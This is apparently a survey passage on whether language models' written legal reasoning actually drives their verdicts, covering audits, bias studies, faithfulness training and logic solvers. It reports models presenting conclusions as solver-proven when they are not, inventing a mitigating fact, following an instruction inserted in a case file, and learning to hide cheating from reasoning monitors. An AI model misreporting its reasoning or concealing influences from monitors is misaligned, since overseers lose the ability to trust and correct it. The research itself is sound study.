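With an accuracy of 76.7%, this is 0.588 + 0.054, or about 64%. A model that always tried to apply the stated obligation, but made a mistake in 23% of its answers, would therefore give the same verdict twice in more than a third of these cases. The formula fits the ContractNLI results well:

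| Model | Accuracy, full sample | Expected rate of change | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ-14B (identical figures) | 76.7% | 64% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 61% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 61% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7% | 51% | 50.0% |

The close fit is partly luck, since each observed rate comes from only 10 to 12 contracts. Still, error alone can explain these results.

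The formula explains the other two datasets less well. On the Article 8 questions, Qwen3-8B was right 88.9% of the time, so the formula predicts that its verdict would change in 80% of the cases where the correct answers differ. It changed in 48.1% of them. Sadhu and colleagues ran this test with five models on each dataset, and all ten rates are below what the formula predicts. Six are below 50%, which the formula can't produce for any accuracy a.

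The models evidently tended to give the same answer to both questions. They may have judged the facts without much regard to the article, as Sadhu and colleagues suspect. A general tendency to answer "no violation" would have the same effect. The second question in each pair may also have been harder. The published accuracy can't rule this out, because it covers only the first question and comes from a different sample of cases. Accuracy on both questions in the cases where the answers differ would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

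Other results show that the law in the question did have some effect. When the researchers reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when they swapped the article. On SCOTUS, more accurate models tended to change their answers more often. Qwen3-14B, with 73.3% accuracy, changed 30.0% of its answers, while Llama-3.3-70B, with 96.7% accuracy, changed 76.7%. Across the seven models, accuracy and the rate of change had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that some of the insensitivity came from a lack of skill. The ECHR results do not show this pattern.

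In a further check, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the second article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the ECHR verdicts, and for two of the five models it changed more than the real swap did. They treat this rate as a measure of general instability, but some of the changes may be correct. The Court had found a violation of Article 8 in half of the 30 cases, and a model that treated the placeholder as meaningless should switch to "no violation" in all of those.

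### Error or unfaithfulness

An unchanged verdict can be wrong and still have a faithful explanation. Suppose the model writes that reading a prisoner's medical letters is degrading treatment and therefore violates Article 3. The model has misapplied the article, but this mistake may be what produced the verdict.

A changed verdict doesn't establish faithfulness either. The article is in the prompt, so it can affect the verdict without the written analysis playing any part. The audit tests whether the verdict depends on the law in the question, not whether it depends on the stated reasoning.

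The researchers also used hidden states to find each verdict's commitment point, which never came before the model named the article. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the method might have produced this result in any case, because the models named the article in their first sentence and the earliest reading of the hidden states was at the end of that sentence. The result therefore may not show that naming the law came first and shaped the decision.

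Repeating the authority later also doesn't show that the verdict depends on it. On SCOTUS, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answers most often but mentioned the issue area again after committing in only 10% of cases. Qwen3-14B changed its answers least often but mentioned the issue area again every time. Judging reliance on the law by repetition would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

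The models' verdicts also often followed an instruction that the researchers had inserted in the case file.

These rates are rough because each comparison has only 30 cases. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% on ECHR runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The audit supports the conclusion that a model can cite the correct law even when its verdict doesn't depend on that law, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how often this happens.

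### Which words in the case affect the verdict

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each phrase, and each combination of phrases, in a description of the facts of a case contributed to the model's score for the correct charge.

In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model has to name Andy's offence. Legal experts picked out ten phrases, such as "bit" and "with a shovel", and the researchers hid every possible combination of them, which gave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the case. For each version, they calculated how strongly the model favoured the answer "assault", using the log-odds of the words in that answer.

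They then separated the effect of each phrase from the effect of combinations. Suppose the score is 0 with both "bit" and "with an axe" hidden, 1 with only "bit" visible, 2 with only "with an axe" visible, and 4 with both visible. The two phrases contribute 1 and 2 separately, so the combination adds another 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. For any set of phrases S, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

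where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible. The researchers call this an AND interaction, because it takes effect only when all the phrases in S are present. They also calculate OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of the phrases is present. Their software divides the score between the two kinds in the way that leaves as few sizeable effects as possible.

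Chen and colleagues proved that these effects reproduce the model's score for every version of the case, and they present this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. The proof is weak support for that claim because there is an AND effect for every combination of phrases, so some set of effects would match any 1,024 scores, even random ones. The more informative result is that most of the effects are close to zero, so a fairly short list describes how the score responds to the facts.

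Next, 16 legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant to Andy's offence, irrelevant to it, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases mostly described something Bob did. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divide an OR interaction equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' share as reliable.

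SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly answered "assault". These are some of the effects of single phrases on its score:

| Phrase | Whose conduct it describes | Effect on the score for "assault" |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy's | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob's | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob's | +0.19 |
| "death" | Bob's | −1.04 |

Only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects was reliable. The model seems to have associated the shovel with assault regardless of who was holding it. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, also gave the right answer, and 44.5% of its effects were reliable. The researchers tested two legal and two general models on 100 cases from each of several datasets. They report that more than half of the interactions were unreasonable or wrong grounds for the verdict.

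This measure probably exaggerates the problem because it adds up the sizes of the effects and ignores whether they are positive or negative. In the table, the three phrases about Bob contribute 0.93 + 0.19 − 1.04 = +0.08, so together they hardly changed the score. Chen and colleagues found that more than 60% of the effects cancelled out in this way. The result also depends on how the experts classified the phrases. For example, they marked "had an argument" as irrelevant, although a lawyer might use it as evidence of motive.

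A simpler test in the same paper is more convincing. Two men with a knife rob a victim on a dark road, and SaulLM has to name their offence. The model answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a police officer, but "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job has no bearing on whether this was robbery, yet it changed the answer even though more than 80% of the effects in this case counted as reliable.

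The researchers did not compare any of these causes with stated reasons, because they measured the score for the charge immediately after the case description, before the model could write any reasoning. Their results therefore don't support their broader claim that models that write long chains of thought are only guessing from a few nearby words. Reasoning about who did what might have corrected the mix-up between Andy and Bob.

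### Changing the facts and the people

According to Sadhu and colleagues, Jambula's 2026 method FACET changes the facts of US tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether the model's account of which factors mattered also changes. The account changed for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. A model may have encountered these standard factors so often in training that it cites them whatever the facts are. If so, the parts of an explanation that most resemble a textbook would be the least informative about the particular case.

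The largest experiment on how the people in a case affect a model's decision, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), did not ask for reasons. It started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. Each version changed one of 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court. The experiment left out cases where the characteristic was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

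They gave these versions to 16 models and recorded the prison terms. On average, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents. Some of these changes could be random, so the researchers also tested whether the sentences moved in a consistent direction. They used a regression that compares different versions of the same case:

ln(months + 1) = effect of the characteristic + effect of the case + error.

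The analysis covered 96 values of the characteristics, such as "female" compared with "male". Chance alone would make about ten of the 96 significant at the 10% level. With the models' randomness setting at zero, 14 of the 15 models tested had more significant results than chance would explain.

Where gender had a significant effect, the models generally treated women more leniently. Defendants with rural household registration tended to get longer sentences. Studies of real courts have found both patterns. Models that predicted the actual sentences more accurately also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the disparities from the judgments. Even so, their predictions were off by 65 months on average.

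Hu and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers, so there were no stated reasons to compare with these effects. This gap matters particularly for legal syllogisms. A statute on theft does not mention household registration, so a syllogism based on it would normally leave registration out. If registration lengthened the defendant's sentence, the syllogism would be incomplete, but a reader could not tell from the text. The researchers suggest that writing a chain of thought might reduce the bias, but they did not test this systematically. A DeepSeek reasoning model was not noticeably fairer than the others.

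Readers can't reliably guess what an explanation omits, because the direction of a bias is sometimes unexpected. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, for example, both the models and the human participants were biased against White defendants.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 fictional US criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions with short justifications. For most of the models, a defendant's courtroom statement worked better on jurors whose background was similar to the defendant's. Some jurors mentioned this openly in their justifications. One, played by GPT-5 Mini, wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion".

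These quotations show that a model can name a personal sympathy that affected its decision, but Wu did not count how often the justifications mentioned the juror's background when it had affected the verdict. The software also replaced any answer whose verdict disagreed with its justification, which would have removed some of the most obvious failures. Wu had also told the models to play jurors with particular backgrounds, so mentioning those backgrounds was part of the role. A model asked to be an impartial judge might be less likely to mention the same influence.

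### The quality of the advocate

Judges should respond to good arguments, but the outcome should not depend too much on which side has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this in language models using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each appeal had at least one dissenting judge, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about the right answer.

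Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and then named the winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to the sides at random. If the identity of the advocate made no difference, each would win about half of its trials against any other. The researchers therefore define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

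p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

The 20 versions of the judge tested differed in model, size and amount of reasoning, and all were persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time with the least persuadable judge and more than 90% with the most persuadable. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were harder to persuade than the DeepSeek models. More reasoning did not consistently make a judge more or less persuadable.

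Stronger advocates don't seem to win only because they think of points that weaker ones miss. When the researchers gave all the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, the differences in persuadability hardly changed.

A low score isn't necessarily good, since a judge that ignored the arguments and always picked the first party would also score close to zero. In a finely balanced case, the better argument may deserve to win, so a high score isn't always bad. But the experiment identifies an influence that is unlikely to appear in a model's opinion. A reader can learn from the opinion that the tenant's argument was stronger, but not that the landlord would have won with a different advocate.

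Suttle and Lillis did not compare the judges' reasons with these effects. They mention that the party named on the last line occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it, but they didn't count these contradictions because that would have meant checking 24,000 responses by hand. In such cases, either the reasoning did not determine the verdict or the model wrote the wrong name by mistake.

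### Precedent and sympathy

Experiments on real judges give some idea of how well people's stated reasons match what influences them. In one, US federal judges decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The judges responded to sympathy but not noticeably to precedent. In their written reasons, they discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

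Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated this experiment with GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The original researchers had found the same pattern among law students. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules without much regard to other considerations.

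Their later replication, with GPT-5, used a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

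In the war crimes case, precedent affected GPT-4o's decision, so an opinion from it that relied on precedent would have named at least one actual influence. The judges' opinions emphasised precedent, which had little effect on their decisions, and left out sympathy, which did affect them. But these experiments compare decisions and do not establish that a model's written analysis produced its verdict. In the lecture, Posner said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

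The finding that models ignore sympathy seems to conflict with the biases that Hu and colleagues found. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. An appeal on a single point of law has two possible outcomes, and a clear rule can settle it. A prison term can vary by many months within the range the law allows, so small influences can change it, and an experiment with tens of thousands of cases can detect them. A model could therefore be a strict formalist about guilt and still give some groups of defendants longer sentences.

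Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the formalism more broadly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. In the scenarios, a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome in the particular case. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision rather than make their own reduced the formalism somewhat, but they remained far more rigid than people.

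This study examines stated reasons as well as decisions. Under the instruction to follow the law, considerations of justice were largely absent from both, so the reasons at least broadly matched the measured influences on the decisions. The reasons could still be post-hoc rationalisations.

Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. This suggests that the models didn't need to write out their reasons to reach their verdicts. But the models' decisions also varied much less than people's, so there was less for written reasons to change. A model that always applies a clear rule will give the same answer with or without an explanation, and the explanation may still correctly identify the rule.

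## Training and logic solvers that tie the answer to the steps

If a model can reach a verdict without using its written reasons, readers have little reason to rely on them. To address this, some developers train the model so that its answers match its reasoning, while others have the model write formulas and use an ordinary program to calculate the answer from them. Both approaches go further than the legal templates described earlier, which still let the model go directly from the facts to the verdict.

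### Rewards for a four-step rationale

Kang and colleagues published Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), a training method for Chinese criminal cases, in August 2026. It trains a model to write four steps before its answer: the key facts, the statutory articles that apply to them, the charge, and the sentence.

In the first stage of training, a large "teacher" model reads the facts of a case together with the court's judgment and writes a four-step rationale. A smaller model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then learns to produce both the rationale and the judgment from the facts alone. This stage uses 239,515 cases. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. The model writes five responses to each case, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

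The score is a weighted sum, with 75% for legal accuracy, 6.25% for structure and 18.75% for consistency. Legal accuracy includes separate rewards for the articles, the charge and the sentence. If A is the set of articles the court applied and Â the set the model names, the article reward is precision times recall:

R_article = (|Â ∩ A| / |Â|) × (|Â ∩ A| / |A|)

The sentence reward has the exponential form given earlier, exp(−3·|Ŝ − S|/S).

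In one published example, a man pushed his neighbour during a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke a leg. The court applied Article 234, on intentional injury, and sentenced him to 12 months. The model named the same article and charge but predicted 10 months. Its article reward is (1/1) × (1/1) = 1, and its sentence reward is exp(−3 × 2/12) = exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. If it had also listed Article 67, on voluntary surrender, the article reward would have fallen to (1/2) × (1/1) = 0.5.

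The model did discuss Article 67 in its fourth step. It started from a sentence of about a year and reduced it to 10 months, citing a surrender that the case description doesn't mention. The model apparently invented this mitigating fact, and without it the prediction would have been close to the court's 12 months.

The rewards for structure and consistency can't detect an invention like this. The structure reward checks only that all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency reward is the average of three scores: how well the articles fit the words in the case description, whether those articles govern the charge, and whether the sentence is typical for the charge. The software takes the articles, charge and sentence from the final answer, not from the steps. Four irrelevant paragraphs that were long enough, followed by the same answer, would therefore earn the same rewards.

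JPO does make predictions much more accurate. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 cases from CAIL2018:

| Stage | Articles (F1) | Charge (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.584 | 0.539 | 0.194 |
| After learning from rationales | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.399 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.521 |

Part of the improvement must come from training on so many real judgments, and the four-step format seems to add less. On the researchers' own dataset, the same training with free-form reasoning scored 0.907 on charges and 0.503 on sentences, compared with 0.928 and 0.551 with the four steps.

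Kang and colleagues also claim a lead of about 7 points over VERDICT, the best earlier system, after recalculating their scores as averages over charges instead of cases. The recalculated scores match the originals to three decimal places. Two different averages are unlikely to agree that closely, so the size of the lead is doubtful.

Legal experts also rated the rationales higher after reinforcement learning. Three of them rated 800 cases without knowing which model had written each rationale, and they found the charge step satisfactory in 77% of cases, up from 59%. This is good evidence that the steps became legally sounder, but it doesn't show that the model used them to reach its answer.

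### A teacher that knows the verdict

The teacher model sees the court's judgment, so it can work backwards from it. In early experiments, Kang and colleagues let the teacher explain the verdict in any order, and it started with the verdict and then argued towards it. A model trained on such explanations learns to rationalise. The researchers then required the teacher to move from the facts to the legal articles, the charge and the sentence. The teacher still knew the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that its rationales may be post-hoc.

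To see whether the final model responded to the facts, legal collaborators took 500 test cases and edited one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The edit should have changed the outcome. The researchers counted how often the model's articles, charge or sentence moved in the legally expected direction:

| Model | Changed as expected |
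|---|---|
| Before training | 43% |
| After learning from rationales | 61% |
| JPO, with a teacher that argued from the verdict | 60% |
| JPO, with a teacher that argued from the facts | 83% |

The test that produced the 83% can't establish that the written steps drive the prediction, although Kang and colleagues take the result as evidence that they do. The collaborators edited the facts but never the rationale, and a changed fact can also affect the answer directly.

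The two versions of JPO have similar sentence scores on ordinary cases (0.522 and 0.551), but the version trained on backward explanations missed far more of the edited facts. Accuracy on ordinary cases would hardly have revealed this problem. Even the better version failed to respond properly in 85 of the 500 cases (17%).

### A reward for reasoning that raises confidence

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, use a reward that depends more directly on the reasoning text. They calculate how strongly the model favours its answer with the reasoning in front of it and again without the reasoning. For a question q, reasoning r and answer a, the difference is

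ΔQ = score(a | q, r) − score(a | q),

where the score is the average of the model's raw token scores for the answer. The reward for a correct answer is then multiplied by σ(0.2 · ΔQ). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reasoning leaves the score unchanged, the multiplier is σ(0) = 0.5. If it raises the score by 5, the multiplier is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and if it lowers the score by 5, the multiplier is about 0.27. A wrong answer earns nothing for accuracy, however much the reasoning supports it.

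This multiplier raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on sentencing from 56.2% to 67.1%. It added only about 1 percentage point on charges and nothing on calculating sums of money.

Unlike JPO's consistency reward, ΔQ measures how the text affects the answer, but the easiest way to produce that effect is to state the answer. Reasoning that ends with "the defendant therefore committed theft" will make "theft" a likely next word, even if the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote anything. The training also raised the model's confidence when it answered without reasoning, so it is not clear that its answers came to depend more on the written steps.

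A model rewarded for writing steps that agree with its answer can earn the same reward by deriving the answer from the steps or by choosing an answer first and writing steps to match. On easy cases, the second way may be simpler to learn. The reward alone therefore does not make the steps a cause of the answer.

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same and change how the model learns from it. In one version, they block attention from the answer to the prompt while calculating the parameter updates. The updates can then make a right answer more likely mainly by improving the reasoning or the model's use of it. They trained models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, on mathematics without hints, and on repairing code, where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. They report that their methods made shortcuts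 more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow a wrong hint. But the block applies only during training, so a finished model can still use the direct path from prompt to answer. They did not test legal cases.

### Reasoning that predicts other answers

One can also train for faithfulness itself. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do if the question were different. The training works like this:

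1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and keep a copy without it.
2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
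5. Training makes the model more likely to write reasoning that led to correct predictions and less likely to write reasoning that did not. The process then repeats.

The method rewards a model for saying it followed the professor when the professor's opinion changed its answer, and for not saying so when the opinion didn't change it. It doesn't discourage the model from following the professor.

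Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it detects and the share of other answers it correctly clears. A simulator that suspected a cue every time would detect all the cue-driven answers but clear none of the others, so it would score zero. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, one of them about law. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Describing the test to a Qwen model in the prompt raised its score by only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

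In one of the legal questions, a man who can't pay for dinner sets fire to waste paper in the restaurant's toilet as a diversion, and the fire chars the ceiling. The law defines arson as the malicious burning of any structure. He is guilty under both options, under A because he set the fire to commit an unlawful act and under B because he was reckless about damage to the restaurant. The prompt also includes the claim that a Stanford professor, Robert Sapolsky, favours B.

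Before training, the Qwen model argued that malice includes recklessness and chose B. It mentioned Sapolsky, but only as someone whose view fitted the argument. After training, it argued that A was the better answer, then wrote that it would defer to Sapolsky and chose B. The model chooses A without the cue, so the reasoning it wrote after training describes Sapolsky's influence more faithfully.

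The argument for A is also worse law. Hase and Potts call it correct, but malice in arson normally means intending the burning or being reckless about it, and planning to leave without paying is neither. The professor's option seems to be right. Training for faithfulness has replaced a sound argument that hid the real influence with an unsound one that discloses it. The unsound argument is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to trust the model on arson.

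The improvement was mostly limited to cues in favour of an option, where training raised the score from 34% to 72%. When a cue argued against an option, for instance by labelling it incorrect, the same model's score rose only from 53% to 57%. The researchers also tried ordinary variations of the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's predictions then improved by only about 2 points on the sentence questions. They also improved on the law questions, but because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on cues did not carry over to these variations, nor did training on the variations carry over to cues.

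This matters for legal use because influences in a real case are rarely as obvious as a professor's opinion. In another experiment, Hase and Potts rewarded the model for explaining in advance how a cue would affect it, but the model had to guess which cue to discuss. The case file includes a defendant's occupation, age and household registration, and a model may likewise have no way to know which of them a reader will ask about.

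Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures can be seen only by comparing a model's responses to related inputs. JPO's consistency reward is computed from one response at a time, so a model can get the full reward while giving two defendants different sentences for the same conduct. Counterfactual simulation at least compares two responses.

### Training a model to acknowledge an influence

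Sometimes training encourages a shortcut. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. They had first trained one copy of the model to acknowledge cues.

One training example asks whether a US state may forbid its agencies to buy from companies that do business with Cuba. Without a cue, the model reasoned that the law interferes with federal foreign policy and is unconstitutional. When a cue made it look as if the model had already chosen another option, the model switched to that option. Claude edited the original reasoning to give the earlier choice as the reason for the switch, and Llama trained on the edited text.

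The researchers trained on two kinds of cue and tested mainly on five others. They compared this model with an unprepared copy and with one that they had trained to ignore cues:

| Preparation | Acknowledged the cue after the flawed reward | Followed the cue without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| Training to acknowledge cues | 94% | 6% |

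The preparation did not stop the model from using the cues, since all three copies followed them almost every time once the reward favoured it. But it did change how often a reader could find out. A model that openly relies on an improper factor is still unacceptable in court, but someone can notice the problem and set the decision aside.

The 94% is limited evidence of faithfulness. Nearly every answer followed the cue, so a model that had learned to mention any cue it saw would score as well as one that reported its influences accurately. Hase and Potts's measure penalises false acknowledgements, and in their comparison it rose by 27 points with their method and by 5 points with this one.

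The copy trained to ignore cues also shows how such training can backfire. Before training with the flawed reward, it followed cues less often than the other copies. Afterwards, it followed them as often as the others did, and its output almost never mentioned this.

Penalising what a model writes can backfire in a similar way. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The researchers advise developers against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought during training.

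The same could happen with a legal model. If training penalised any mention of a defendant's household registration, the model would write judgments that never mention it. The punishment might still depend on it, but the text would no longer show this.

### Leaving the conclusion to a solver

A separate program can make an answer depend on written steps without any training. The language model translates the text into a formal language, and the program derives the answer from the translation. The program doesn't receive the original question, so it can't derive the answer directly from the prompt. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues proposed an early version of this method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

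For contracts, the question is often whether a clause P supports a statement H. A logic solver can decide this by searching for a possible situation in which a set of formulas is true. If it finds none, the formulas are unsatisfiable. The test has three outcomes:

- P *entails* H if "P and not H" is unsatisfiable.
- P *contradicts* H if "P and H" is unsatisfiable.
- Otherwise P is *neutral* towards H.

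Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, give the example of a clause under which the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to test is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. One way to write the two as formulas is

```
P:  for every use u,  Permitted(u) → Disclosed(u)
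H:  for every use u,  Permitted(u) → Stated(u)
```

where Disclosed(u) means that u serves the purpose for which the information was disclosed, and Stated(u) that it serves a purpose stated in the agreement.

Suppose a company discloses a design so that the recipient can prepare a bid, but the agreement doesn't mention bids. Using the design for the bid satisfies P and violates H. This makes "P and not H" satisfiable, so P does not entail H. If the agreement does mention bids, the same use satisfies both formulas, so P does not contradict H either, and the result is neutral.

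Many lawyers would read the clause as supporting the statement, because they would assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. The solver needs that assumption as a formula:

```
B:  for every use u,  Disclosed(u) → Stated(u)
```

By P, any permitted use must serve the purpose of disclosure. With B added, it must therefore also serve a stated purpose. No permitted use can violate H, so "P and B and not H" is unsatisfiable and the statement follows.

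Such assumptions are common. When Wang and colleagues relabelled part of ContractNLI by this strict test, 71 examples changed from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral. Two annotators applying the test agreed on only 81% of labels, mostly because they differed over whether a clause needed an extra assumption.

### Imitating the solver

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of answering these questions, using 610 examples and five models. The plain prompt contained the annotation guidelines. The structured prompt added the steps that a translation into logic requires, but asked for the answer directly. In the other two methods, the model translated the text into formulas, then either gave the result itself, as if it had run a solver, or wrote code for the solver Z3.

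| Model | Plain | Structured | Imitated solver | Real solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. The structured prompt lowered accuracy for all five models, mainly because they labeled even more neutral statements as entailed. Having the models write formulas and imitate the solver gave higher accuracy than the plain prompt for three of the five. Using the real solver was more accurate than the plain prompt only with Claude's formulas.

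When Claude imitated the solver, its answers were right 8.5 percentage points more often than the solver's, although both started from Claude's formulas. So in at least 8.5% of cases, Claude gave a correct answer that the solver did not derive. The extra accuracy presumably came from Claude's own reading of the clause, which could supply an assumption missing from the formulas.

Wang and colleagues call it *scope laundering* when a model presents a conclusion as the result of formal reasoning, but running the solver on the formulas gives a different result. Typically, the model reports that the clause entails or contradicts the statement, but the solver returns neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the cases where Qwen's code was unusable, its rate was 28.6%.

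The mismatch shows that the formulas do not support the reported result, but it does not show how the model reached that result. The model may have ignored the formulas, or tried to work through them and made a mistake. Either way, the answer appears to be backed by a proof when it is not. A simple remedy is to run the solver and check the reported result against its output.

The model imitating the solver also overlooked constraints in its own formulas. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, this made it miss an entailment or a contradiction that the solver correctly reported.

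### From the text to the formula

A solver guarantees only one of the two steps between a contract and a conclusion:

```
contract text ────────► formulas ────────► conclusion
            language model          solver
            (no guarantee)       (guaranteed)
```

If the formulas are wrong, the solver will still draw a valid conclusion from them, because it applies invented rules the same way as real ones. One clause in the study requires either party to return all materials on request, and the model had to test whether the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation included rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, none of which appear in the clause.

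Contradictory formulas are even more dangerous. If P can't be true in any situation, neither "P and H" nor "P and not H" can be true, so P both entails and contradicts every statement. The researchers therefore checked the formulas for contradictions before accepting a result.

Some models also had trouble writing code that would run. After three rounds of corrections, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with 6.1% for GPT-OSS and none for Claude. These failures explain much of the solver's poor accuracy with the weaker models, and newer models would probably do better. Missing assumptions are a harder problem, since even the annotators disagreed about them.

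Some legal questions are decided almost entirely by how the facts are translated into logic. In the arson case, a solver could apply the rule that a reckless burning of a structure is arson, but someone must first decide whether lighting paper in a toilet bin was reckless. If the language model decides this, the professor's opinion can influence its decision. The proof would still be valid, and the professor's opinion would not appear in it.

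The formulas do give a lawyer something specific to correct. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral result, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the confidentiality example, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. If it does, the lawyer adds B and the solver returns an entailment; otherwise the result stays neutral. The solver always computes its result from the corrected formulas, whereas a model may answer without using a correction to its written reasoning, as Somov and colleagues found.

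## What a model's written reasons can be used for in law

Neither training nor a logic solver yet guarantees that a model's written reasons produced its verdict. How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the reasons. Barez and colleagues sorted research papers by asking what would go wrong if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. The same question also works for legal uses.

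| Use of the written reasons | If the reasons turned out to be unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Checking whether an argument holds | The check would still be valid |
| Telling a party why they lost | The legal grounds might still stand, but the account of what decided the case would be false |
| Finding bias | A text that mentions no bias would show nothing |
| Auditing a system | Admissions would still be useful leads, but a clean record would prove little |
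| Predicting the next decision | Predictions from the stated reasons would often fail |

Only checking the argument needs nothing beyond a sound argument.

### How often researchers assume faithfulness

Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o apply this question to the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels. It classified 217 papers as containing a method or safety claim that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Another 152 presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation, but nothing else in them depended on it.

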